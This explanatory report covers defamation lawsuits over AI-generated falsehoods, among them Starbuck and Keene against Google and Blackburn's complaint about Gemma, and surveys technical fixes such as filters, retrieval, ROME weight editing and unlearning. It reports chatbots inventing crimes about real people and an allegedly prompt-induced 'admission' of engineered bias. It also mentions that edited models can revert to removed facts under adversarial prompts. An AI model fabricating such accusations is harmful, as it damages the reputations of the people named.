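To show publication, Starbuck described two people who had approached him. One was a woman whose mothers' group had found assault allegations in a biography by Google's AI, and the other thought he had been at the Capitol riot. He also alleged that the AI's output included an admission that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams considered these allegations enough for now, but noted that proving who received the statements may be difficult later.

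In late 2023 Starbuck found that Bard, a predecessor of Gemini, linked him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution. In Adams's opinion, these statements are relevant only to what Google knew by 2025. This episode is sometimes confused with the case itself, and Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) presents Bard's statements as ones Google could be liable for.

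#### Keene v. Google

While in prison, James Keene agreed to befriend Larry Hall, an inmate whom investigators suspected of several murders, and get him to talk. His story became the television series *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women.

Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Google had argued that its summaries were starting points for research, not statements of fact, and pointed to a warning that AI "may include mistakes". The parties disputed whether any warning had appeared, so Durkin couldn't resolve the point at this stage. The court treats Keene as a limited public figure, someone well known in connection with a particular matter,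 so he has to prove actual malice.

Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, while Delaware requires only that it be possible. Keene's success at this stage is therefore slightly stronger evidence for his claim than Starbuck's is for his own, though neither man has had to prove anything yet.

The cause may also be easier to trace. Another alleged answer placed Keene in a prison in Butner, North Carolina, where Hall is serving a life sentence. The summary probably attributed Hall's sentence to Keene, much as Copilot described a court reporter as the criminal in his own stories. If so, Google's records should show which web pages the system retrieved.

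#### Claims about businesses and official findings

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is suing Google over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive practices. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result and is seeking more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. In January 2026 the federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts. Unlike Walters, Wolf River has evidence from readers who apparently believed the statement and acted on it. If the courts treat the company as a private figure, it will probably need to prove only negligence.

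Two newer suits concern exaggeration. The Securities and Exchange Commission accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens. A federal court found that he had failed to register the sale, but never ruled that he had committed fraud. AI products from Google and xAI allegedly told users that the court had found fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counts these as the eighth and ninth US suits of this kind, and notes that newspapers often face similar claims for overstating what a document says. The dispute here is more about truth than about warnings, and the statement that a court found fraud appears to be false.

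### A chatbot's "admission"

Unlike the plaintiffs in the older cases, Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike, including him. If Google had deliberately built in such a bias, he would hardly need to argue that it was reckless.

Google replied that manipulative prompts had produced the answer. It added that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the figure of 2.8 million users from a chatbot that, by his own account, constantly lied about him.

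Adams declined to dismiss the allegation because accepting Google's explanation, which might be right, would mean drawing an inference against the plaintiff. Before the parties had exchanged any evidence, she would not rule out that the AI can examine its own design, knows that Google built it to defame people like Starbuck, and reported this accurately. She called the theory "sensational", a word Calvert (2026) also uses in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, and left it open to re-examination once there is evidence of how the AI produced the answer.

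Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written extensively about AI and libel, had already called such chatbot statements "red herrings" in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025). He doubts that they count as evidence of the facts, let alone as admissions, which are statements by a party to a case, or by someone speaking for it, that the other side can use against it.

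The science mostly supports Volokh, because models can sometimes report their own tendencies or internal states, but not reliably. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices that never described the habit in words. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking. In experiments at Anthropic the same year, researchers inserted a concept into Claude's activations and asked whether it detected anything unusual. The best version correctly detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

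Models can also give a convincing but wrong explanation of how they reached an answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Its activations showed two parallel calculations, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit. It had apparently learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to add.

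The alleged admission also goes well beyond describing a tendency. A model might correctly report that it tends to describe conservatives harshly, but whether executives wanted that is a fact about events inside Google. The weights would contain that fact only if the training text described those events, and a model could easily acquire the same tendency without anyone intending it. Using a chatbot also doesn't change its weights, so they can't keep a running count of the people it has misled. The model would have needed access to Google's records to report that number.

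Someone could test the admission by asking the same model, in the same words, whether Google had engineered it to harm each of twenty other people, including prominent liberals and a few invented names. If the model produced the same admission every time, the one about Starbuck would not be evidence of intent. If it did so only for conservatives, that would be some evidence that its answers vary with a person's politics, but not that Google planned this. Google's emails, training instructions and test results would be far better evidence of intent, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

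### Senator Blackburn and Gemma

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 30 October 2025 about the company's Gemma models. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma had produced a claim that a state trooper did so during her 1987 campaign for the state senate. No such accusation exists, and her campaign was in 1998. The links given as support led to error pages or unrelated articles. Blackburn called the answer defamation, not a "harmless hallucination", and alleged a pattern of bias against conservatives.

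Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try out its models. The company said Gemma was a tool for developers and was never meant for the public to use for factual questions. It kept Gemma available to developers by other means.

As a senator, Blackburn would have had to prove actual malice if she had sued. Her letter doesn't show that anyone at Google knew of the accusation before Gemma produced it, or that any member of the public had read it. Supporting the charge of bias would require comparing Gemma's answers about senators from both parties.

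The withdrawal shows that a company can quickly stop offering a model through a particular product when it wants to. But Gemma's weights were already public, so the withdrawal had no effect on the copies people had downloaded.

### Is it reckless to leave a known falsehood in place?

Walters lost partly because nobody at OpenAI could have known that the particular reply would probably be false. The newer plaintiffs say they told the company that the replies about them were false.

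Starbuck posted about Bard in December 2023 and tagged Pichai. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He says Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 outputs. Keene says he complained in May and June 2025, and that Google privately apologised for an unknown error by its AI. His amended complaint, filed on 14 October 2026, lists further outputs up to late September 2026.

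They argue that a newspaper that learns a story is false and prints it again the next day has published a known falsehood. When a chatbot repeats an accusation after a complaint, that is arguably a new publication, unlike an old article in an archive. Volokh thinks that continuing to publish the accusation after Google's executives and lawyers had actual knowledge might be enough to show actual malice. Adams also notes that courts have treated a refusal to correct a known error as evidence of actual malice.

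The defence first distinguishes running a model from reprinting an article. Crowell's analysis suggests that companies will argue that no human chose to publish a hallucination, so a court has no intention to examine. In *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court held that the newspaper's failure to retract the advertisement did not adequately prove actual malice. That holding helps Google less than it seems to, because the *Times* did not keep publishing the advertisement after the complaint.

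A stronger defence is that the falsehoods keep changing. Keene first complained about false claims of murders and a life sentence. The outputs he dates to late September 2026 call him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" and mention a weapons conspiracy. He has a drug conviction but denies ever selling guns. So Google would not have learned from a complaint about the murders that these later statements were wrong. Starbuck's 22 outputs range from sexual assault to a shooting to false claims of military service. The court hasn't seen his letters, so nobody can yet say which of these they covered.

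A company can have reason to doubt what its model will say about someone without predicting the exact words. If a model has invented five crimes for the same man, the people responsible for it have good reason to doubt the next accusation. Under the Supreme Court's 1968 test, serious doubts are enough, but Starbuck would have to prove that those people actually had them.

A rule that treated every complaint as knowledge would also be easy to abuse. A corrupt official could complain about a true report of his conviction, and a cautious company might remove it, which would be bad for voters. A complaint should carry more weight when it comes with evidence or when the company can easily check it, as it often can with an alleged conviction. Accusations with no public record are harder to check, since a company can't prove that something never happened.

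The company may also believe the complaint but have no reliable way to repair the model. Suppose 10,000 people a month ask a chatbot about a politician, and 20% of the answers, or 2,000, falsely accuse him of assault. After he complains, the company adds a filter that lowers the rate to 0.5%, or 50 answers a month. It knows some false answers will still get through, but it has made a serious effort to stop them. The reasoning in Walters would favour the company, because holding it liable for the remaining 50 answers would come close to strict liability. If the company had read the complaint and done nothing, the same reasoning would help it much less.

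The lack of a perfect fix is therefore a weak excuse for doing nothing. A company can have the model decline questions about the person's criminal record, or use an output filter to block the accusation while it looks for a better solution. These measures have drawbacks and may not work well, but a company that tries none of them is choosing to let the accusation continue. If it tried several and they failed, the attempts would be good evidence that it wasn't indifferent to the truth.

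Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams found no authority that required him to do so in a complaint. The question will matter more if the case goes further, because one way to show actual malice, as she describes it, is that the responsible people at Google knew of the statements and failed to act "even while they could do so".

Starbuck would also have to show that the people responsible for what the AI publishes knew. A letter to the legal department doesn't prove that the engineers knew about it. Adams wouldn't assume that the lawyers had no responsibility for what the AI publishes, especially since building and running such a product is a team effort. Otherwise a company could protect itself by keeping complaints from anyone who could act on them.

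### German courts and Google's own words

German courts can order someone to stop repeating a false statement without finding fault. Fault matters if the plaintiff wants damages. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary order barring xAI from spreading Grok's false claim about the funding of Campact, a campaign group.

The Munich Regional Court examined the issue in more detail in 2026, in a case brought by two local publishers. According to UTS (2026), Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam" to searches for the companies, and those searches produced an AI Overview that wrongly linked them to scams. DW reports that the system had confused the publishers with other companies that really were disreputable, and invented connections between them.

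Google argued that it had not adopted third parties' content as its own. German case law gives search engines some protection when they only display links to other people's pages, but the court found that the AI summary was different. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the summary combined material from several sources into an answer with its own structure, including a list of features of the supposed fraud. The court therefore treated the text as Google's own statement.

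The court also rejected the argument that users know not to trust AI and can check the answer. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that the pages Google's AI overview cited did not support its claims. The ruling is preliminary, and Google plans to appeal.

After the publishers sent Google a formal warning, a search on 10 February 2026 returned much the same answer. In an American case brought by a public figure, the lawyers would have argued over who read that warning and what they believed. The Munich court could grant an injunction without settling either question. The order doesn't compensate the publishers for lost business, but Google faces fines of up to $285,000 if it keeps spreading the false statements.

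## Correcting what a model says about a person

If a court orders a company to stop repeating a false statement about someone, engineers can block the statement, have the product look up a reliable source before it answers, or change the model's weights. Suppose the weights link a councillor's name to a fraud conviction she never had. A filter keeps the claim out of the answer, and a retrieved source gives the model contrary information, but both leave the link in the weights. Changing the weights is meant to replace the link, but the old one often seems to remain.

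The councillor needs a correction that works however people word the question and carries over to the company's next model. It also shouldn't harm anyone else, including people who share her name.

### Blocking a name

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name David Mayer. It would begin a reply, stop at the name and show an error message. CCM's *Why Do Some Names Cause ChatGPT to Crash?* (2024) described the problem as a glitch that certain names seemed to trigger. The other names included Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. ChatGPT could soon write it again, but the other names stayed blocked at first.

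ChatGPT had made false claims about at least two of these people. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue because it falsely described him as having gone to prison over a bribery scandal that he had helped expose. Turley, an American law professor, had written about a sexual harassment allegation that ChatGPT invented and supported with a nonexistent newspaper article. OpenAI didn't explain why it blocked each name, so the link to these complaints is plausible but unconfirmed.

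The most likely mechanism is an output filter. A model that declines to answer usually does so in a full sentence, but here something cut the reply off partway. The names also appeared normally in OpenAI's developer interface, so the model itself could still produce them, along with anything false it had learned about those people.

A block like this usually still works when people reword the question, because it checks the reply. It can also outlast the model, since the company can apply the same filter to the next one. But it affects everyone named Brian Hood. An accountant with that name couldn't have had ChatGPT write his CV, and ChatGPT might have stopped partway through summarizing a web page that mentioned him. The block also did little to help the mayor. It suppressed the true account, in which he was the whistleblower, and the false one could still appear in an answer that called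 him "the mayor" without naming him.

A narrower filter would block only the false claim, as OpenAI said it could do with Max Schrems's date of birth. An accusation is harder to match than a date because it can be worded in many ways. A filter that looks for "convicted of bribery" would miss "did time for taking kickbacks", so the company would need a second model to classify replies by meaning, and that model would make mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies about Hood contain the accusation, and the second model catches 90% of those but also blocks 2% of the rest. It would let 5 accusations through and block 19 harmless replies.

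### Looking up a source

Web search can correct an answer while the weights stay wrong, because the model usually follows the search results in its prompt. noyb reports that ChatGPT no longer calls Arve Hjalmar Holmen a murderer, and web search may be the reason. If the false accusation came from the weights, it could return whenever ChatGPT answers without searching, or in another product that runs the same model.

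Search can also introduce errors, as it did in the Munich publishers' case against Google. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) offers some evidence on how often a system finds the right source but still answers incorrectly. Singh built a system that stores each correction in a table outside the model and looks for a matching entry whenever someone asks a question. When the entries held prose passages, the system found the right one 98.6% of the time but answered correctly only 87.1% of the time. When they held facts that software had extracted from the passages, it found the right entry just as often but answered correctly only 78.2% of the time.

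The gap was much larger on a set of 250 questions about updated facts. The system answered 99.6% correctly when given a clean statement of each new fact, but only 42.8% when given a prose passage containing it. The lower score could reflect failed searches as well as misread passages. A short, plainly worded correction is therefore much safer than a long article that the model has to interpret.

The system also has to recognise when a correction doesn't apply. An entry about Hood the mayor shouldn't affect an answer about Hood the accountant. Singh found that the standard tests can't measure this skill because every question calls for the corrected answer. In 1,689 queries, ignoring the stored correction was never the only right choice. When he removed the relevant entry for half of the questions, choosing well between using and ignoring an entry could improve accuracy by 4.2 percentage points.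 A good score on the standard tests is therefore weak evidence that a correction won't affect answers about other people with the same name.

### Changing the weights with ROME

Model editing tries to replace the false association itself. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, rank-one model editing (ROME). Other methods have since overtaken it, but many build on the same idea.

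Suppose a model completes "Ted Cruz was born in" with "Houston". That is a reasonable guess about a senator from Texas, but Cruz was born in Calgary, Canada.

#### Finding the layer

To find out which part of a model supplies a fact, Meng and colleagues ran each prompt three times, a procedure they call causal tracing:

1. They ran the prompt normally and recorded the activations.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for the name, which made the usual answer less probable.
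3. They repeated the noisy run but restored one recorded vector, at a single layer and position.

The effect of that vector is how much of the answer's probability it brings back:

effect = P(answer with noise and the vector restored) − P(answer with noise)

If noise lowers the probability of an answer from 60% to 5% and restoring one vector raises it to 35%, that vector's effect is 30 percentage points. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability by an average of 18.6 points. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring the neurons' contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's contribution recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that neurons in the middle layers supply facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

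#### A layer as a store of pairs

We can write the activations of a layer's neurons at "Cruz" as a list k, and put the patterns that the neurons add to the vector side by side as the columns of a matrix W. The layer's total contribution is then

v = Wk

ROME treats k as a key that identifies the subject and v as the value stored under that key. To correct what the model says about Cruz, ROME changes the layer so that it returns a different value for Cruz's key.

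#### Inserting a new pair

ROME calculates the key, k\*, by averaging the layer's activations at the end of Cruz's name over 50 short random texts that end with it. To get the new value, v\*, it searches for a vector that makes "Calgary" very probable when it replaces the layer's output at the name. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Ted Cruz is a", which helps preserve what it associates with him in general. ROME then updates the weights:

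Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- W is the old weight matrix and Ŵ the new one.
- Wk\* is what the layer currently returns for Cruz, so v\* − Wk\* is the correction it needs.
- C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, gives less weight to patterns that many subjects share.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.
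- Λ is the correction, scaled so that Ŵk\* comes out as exactly v\*.

The change to W is one column multiplied by one row, which mathematicians call a matrix of rank one. It also affects other people. For someone whose key is k, the layer's output moves by the same correction multiplied by

(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

In a toy example that ignores C, Cruz's key is (1, 0) and the key for John Cornyn, another Republican from Texas, is (0.3, 0.9). The fraction is 0.3, so Cornyn's output moves by 30% of Cruz's correction. Real keys contain thousands of numbers and C reduces the overlap, but people whose keys resemble the target's are still most at risk of having their outputs changed too.

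### What else changes when the birthplace does

A good correction would give the right answer to all of these prompts:

| Prompt after the edit | Right answer | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ted Cruz was born in | Calgary | The edit itself |
| The birthplace of Ted Cruz is | Calgary | A paraphrase |
| The country where Ted Cruz was born is | Canada | An implied fact |
| The US senator born in Calgary is | Ted Cruz | The reverse question |
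| John Cornyn was born in | Houston | An unrelated person |

In GPT-J, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for 99.9% of the edited prompts and 99.1% of the paraphrases. To check for damage to other facts, Meng and colleagues used subjects for which the old answer is true, as Houston is for Cornyn. The right answer was more probable than the new one for 83.0% of these subjects before an edit, 78.9% after a ROME edit, and 10.3% after ordinary training on the new fact. These scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, so they don't show what the model would write.

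Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits work in only one direction, like the facts in the reversal curse, so the reverse question needs a separate edit.

#### Implied facts

ROME does worst on implied facts. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested these with thousands of edits. They counted only successful edits, and only follow-up questions for which the model already had the other facts it needed. For Cruz, they would first check that the model could place Calgary in Canada. Missing background facts therefore can't explain the failures.

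Cohen and colleagues tested several kinds of consequences of an edit, including simple logical ones. For example, if an edit gives someone a new sibling, the model should also say that the sibling has the same mother. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the model accepted these logical consequences 53.8% of the time for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% of the time for popular ones. The researchers suggest that this is because more facts depend on each fact about a popular subject, so a prominent politician is one of the harder cases to correct.

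An edit can also damage facts it should leave alone. After ROME edits to GPT-2, the model still correctly answered only 37.6% of questions about facts on the same subject that the edit should not have affected. Correcting what a model says about Cruz's birthplace could therefore make it wrong about who his wife is.

Cohen and colleagues got their best results without editing the weights at all. They began the prompt with the new fact, in the form "Imagine that...", and with the LLaMA model this beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points. Singh repeated the comparison in 2026, using the same 100 edits for every method:

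| Method | GPT-J-6B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New fact retrieved into the prompt | 39.6% | 43.8% |
| AlphaEdit, a newer weight-editing method | 14.1% | 16.8% |
| ROME | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| No correction | 7.4% | 15.2% |

In Qwen, ROME did no better than leaving the error in place. The prompt probably works better because the model can combine a written fact with others, such as which country Calgary is in. ROME sets its new value to produce one particular answer, so the value may not help with questions that build on that answer. But even with the correct fact in its prompt, the model failed more than half of these tests.

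### Finding a fact doesn't show where to change it

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing the fact should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by editing 652 facts in GPT-J, each at several layers, and comparing the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact and layer.

How strongly tracing linked a fact to a layer was almost unrelated to how well editing that layer worked. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, including layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. Tracing was also of little use for suppressing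 a true fact without inserting a new one.

Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information about a subject over many layers and that a strong enough edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If they are right, an edit can succeed while much of the old association remains. Tracing can still correctly identify where a model normally gets a fact, but that isn't necessarily where an engineer should intervene.

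Later work supports this. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) concludes that editing doesn't erase the original fact and that current methods may only ever suppress it. It also cites earlier findings that edited models can revert to that fact under adversarial prompts. A model edited to remove a false criminal accusation could therefore pass every ordinary test and still repeat the accusation to a determined user.

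### Editing outside the laboratory

Early papers reported success rates close to 100%, partly because of how they scored answers. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe two such scoring practices in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. Researchers fed the model the correct answer token by token while scoring it, so an early mistake couldn't affect the rest. They also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. An edited model could write "Calgary" and then call Cruz a native Texan, and the test would count this as a success.

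Yang and colleagues instead let the models write full answers to ordinary questions and had another model judge them. Six editing methods, each correcting one error at a time in Llama-2-7b-chat, succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% under the old scoring. ROME's success rate was 58.5%. In a separate test on Llama-3-8b, ROME scored 95.4% when the researchers cut answers to the right length and 47.8% when the model stopped by itself. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, then kept repeating his name.

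#### When the correction is a denial

Unlike Cruz's birthplace, an invented crime has no true replacement. The natural correction for Holmen would be "Arve Hjalmar Holmen is not a murderer", but an edit like this could make the problem worse. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that edited models tended to produce the target word whether the edit said that someone "is" or "is not" that thing, and whether or not the question contained "not". The edit seems to strengthen the link between the name and the word despite the denial. The published example concerns an actress's native language, so applying the finding to accusations is an extrapolation.

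One alternative is to make the model forget information rather than correct it, by editing the model towards a neutral output. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this by training the model's response to a sensitive input towards a signal to stop writing.

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may reject an edited fact in that reasoning. *CRANE* (2026) describes models that work from pictures as well as text and sometimes do this when the picture contradicts the fact. A model working from text alone could do the same if it recalls other facts that fit the old answer, such as that many articles call Cruz a Texan. Tests that check only the final answer wouldn't reveal this.

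#### Many corrections to one model

A company with millions of users would receive complaints from many people, so one model would need many edits. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row and then tested all of them. ROME's success rate fell to 0.1%, and MEMIT, a successor built for editing many facts, reached at most 0.2%. A restrained form of ordinary training did best, at 40.5% on average, but it damaged most unrelated answers. Across all the methods and models, only about 21% of unrelated answers stayed intact. Later corrections could therefore undo earlier ones and make the model wrong about people who had never complained.

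How quickly this happens depends on the method. Singh found that ROME lost all its earlier edits within 25, in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, while MEMIT kept all of its edits in the same test on GPT-J. The researchers behind more recent methods report that they last much longer:

- *EtCon* (2025) reports average scores of 44 to 57% in realistic repeated editing, far above the next best method, and stable performance up to 3,000 edits. Its score for leaving unrelated answers alone was only 24 to 34%.
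- *HiEdit* (2026) picks different layers for different facts. Its examples show both early and recent edits still working after 20,000.
- *EngramEdit* (2026) makes its changes through a separate memory. Its edits stayed effective through 5,000, including when the test questions used different wording.

These are advances over ROME, but their results come from different tests and aren't directly comparable. The example test questions in *HiEdit* are about things like which river a ferry crosses. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on the cases a company's complaints desk would handle, with thousands of disputed claims about real people, many of whom share names.

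Making several corrections about the same person is harder still. Robby Starbuck's complaint against Google lists 22 outputs, and corrections to them would all use the key for his name. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents a method designed for editing several facts about one subject. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40.

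### Steering the answer about Obama's wife

Yona and colleagues tried changing a fact without touching the weights. They worked in the layer that contains the Obama neuron and looked for a vector to add at the end of his name that would make the model give a different name for his wife. The search minimised

total penalty = a × (error on the spouse prompts) + b × (error on six other facts) + c × (length of the added vector)

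where a, b and c set how much each part matters. There were four spouse prompts, including "Barack Obama is married to". The six other facts were his birthplace, his party, his having been the 44th president, his daughter Sasha, his vice president and the title of his first book. The second term penalises the vector if it makes the right answers to these less probable.

Yona and colleagues present this as an illustration, and it can't show much about how precise such a correction would be. They used the same four prompts and six facts in the search and the final check, so they didn't test new wording or facts that the search hadn't protected. They also didn't ask who Sasha's mother is or whom Michelle Obama married. A fairer test would keep some prompts and facts out of the search and check those.

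The method's advantage over ROME is that removing the vector restores the original model exactly. But a product would have to add the vector every time the name "Barack Obama" came up, and would need a rule for deciding which people with that name it applies to. Such a rule is easy to write for a former president, but much harder for someone less well known, such as Brian Hood.

### When the next model arrives

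An edit or a steering vector works only with the weights it was made for. When the company trains a new model, the old key and value don't work in it, and the new model may learn the same error from the same text. The company would have to repeat the work for every person it had corrected. Filters and stored sources last longer because they are separate from the model, though the company still has to test whether the new model follows them.

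For a politician like Cruz, retrieval is the best current option. Reliable pages give his birthplace, a model can use them to answer differently worded questions, and the next model can use the same pages. If the error came from a web page, correcting that page could fix both the search results and future training data.

Retrieval is riskier for Holmen. Most web pages about him now concern the false accusation, so a search returns articles that put his name next to the word "murder". The articles explain that ChatGPT invented the story, but a model that misreads them could accuse him again. Having the product look up a short verified statement whenever someone asks about him would be safer than open web search, but the company would then have to keep a file on him, and he wants it to hold less information about him. A narrow filter on the accusation could serve as a backup.

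The next model might also generate a false accusation of a different crime that neither the statement nor the filter covers. The company could save the questions from each complaint and test every new model on them before release, in several wordings and with search both on and off. This wouldn't guarantee a correct answer, but the company would find out about a new accusation before the public did.

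## Making a model forget a person

Some people would rather a model produce no information about them than corrected information. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. Researchers call the material they want to remove the forget set and the material they want to keep the retain set.

The word "unlearning" has a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, a model has unlearned the forget set, the training data to be removed, if nobody can tell it apart from a model trained from scratch on everything else. In the loose sense, it only has to stop revealing that data while otherwise working as before. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adopts the loose goal for language models, because retraining one to make the comparison is generally infeasible.

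A model can meet the loose definition and fail the strict one. In *FAME*, Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) invented a film professional called Monica Hughes, born on 21 March 1987, and trained a model on facts about her. Asked for her date of birth, a model that had never seen those facts guessed 26 July 1984. A model trained on the facts and then made to unlearn them replied that it wasn't well versed in the subject. The refusal hides the date, but it also distinguishes this model from one that never saw the facts.

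The strict definition doesn't require the right answer to become as unlikely as possible, either. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, retrained a model without certain fictional authors and measured the probability it assigned to the true answers about them. The probabilities varied widely, because the remaining text makes some answers easy to guess. For the same reason, a model that had never read about the Leeds dentist Ellen Marsh could still guess that she studied dentistry.

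### Why the strict test rarely applies to a real person

The strict test needs a retrained model for comparison. Lu and colleagues cite a training cost of more than $100 million for GPT-4, so no company will retrain a model like that for each request. Developers can make retraining cheaper by splitting the training data into parts and saving copies of the model trained on only some of them. To remove a document, they resume training from a copy that was not trained on it. Qiu and colleagues note that this guarantees removal, but it doesn't help with a model that has already been trained without saving such copies.

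Retraining also requires finding every document to leave out. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied this problem with songs and books. In one training dataset, they found passages matching "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents. Elsewhere, its lyrics appeared in a computer program, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a review of a sandwich.

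The researchers then had search tools assemble forget sets for 50 works at a time and ran an unlearning method on six models. With one of these tools, the number of passages the models could reproduce fell by an average of 21% for the works they were meant to forget and 23% for the works they were meant to keep. When they used the exact test passages as the forget set, the models could no longer reproduce nearly all of those passages, but they also lost many passages from other works. Facts about a person are probably harder to collect than lyrics, because people can state them in any wording and often without the person's name.

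For very famous people, it is unclear what the retrained model should be like. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) ask what it would mean to forget a former US president. Training data without any document that mentions Barack Obama would also lack much of American history since 2008. Removal makes more sense for a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article, and Maini and colleagues expect erasure requests to concern such rare documents.

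### How the methods work

Most unlearning methods train the model a little further to minimise

total penalty = forget penalty + λ × retain penalty

The retain penalty is usually either the ordinary training penalty on the retain set or a measure of how far the model's answers on that set have drifted from its original answers. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty. The methods differ mainly in the forget penalty. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for the two best-known versions.

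Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. If p is the probability that the model gives to an answer in the forget set, the forget penalty is simply

log p

The loss keeps falling as p, the probability the model assigns to the answer being unlearned, approaches zero, so the training has no natural stopping point. It keeps lowering the probability of answers the model would no longer give, and damages the model's other abilities.

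Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the push fade. Its forget penalty is

(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p₀ is the probability the original model gave to the answer and β controls how gradually the push weakens. This penalty can't fall below zero. With β = 1, the push is as strong as in gradient ascent at the start, 18% as strong once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and 2% as strong at a hundredth.

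Refusal training uses the ordinary training penalty but replaces the answers in the forget set with "I do not know the answer" or a similar reply.

A fourth approach disrupts the model's internal representations. The best-known version, RMU, picks a random direction u and trains the model so that its activations on the forget set move towards that direction:

forget penalty = average of ‖activation − c × u‖²

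where c is a constant. Later layers then receive something close to noise where they would normally receive information about the subject.

Suppose Ellen Marsh asks a company to make its model forget where she works. The retain set includes the employer of Tom Reed, another invented dentist at the same practice. The company uses gradient ascent with a retain penalty and saves the model at several points:

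| Saved model | Probability of Marsh's employer | Probability of Reed's employer | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 2 | Total, λ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 80% | 80% | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| A | 20% | 70% | −1.25 | −0.90 | 0.17 |
| B | 2% | 40% | −3.00 | −2.08 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.1% | 5% | −3.91 | −0.92 | 8.07 |

The best model by this measure is the one with the lowest total. With λ = 1, that is model C, which has nearly forgotten Reed as well. With λ = 5, it is model A, which still names Marsh's employer a fifth of the time. Model B is a compromise that would satisfy few people. By changing λ, we can only choose among the trade-offs a method offers, so a better result requires a better method or better training data.

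### Tests with invented people

Maini and colleagues designed TOFU so that a model made to forget people could be compared with a reference model that never learned about them. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, and the researchers trained a model on them. The task is to make that model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, nothing else in the training data mentions them, so the researchers can create the reference model by leaving the chosen authors out of its training.

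They compare the two models partly by a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of the right answer, reworded

A ratio near 0 means the model strongly favours the truth, and a ratio near 1 means it barely distinguishes the truth from the alternatives. If a statistical test can't tell the unlearned model's ratios from the reference model's, the unlearning has worked by this measure. None of the four methods tested in the 2024 paper unlearned effectively.

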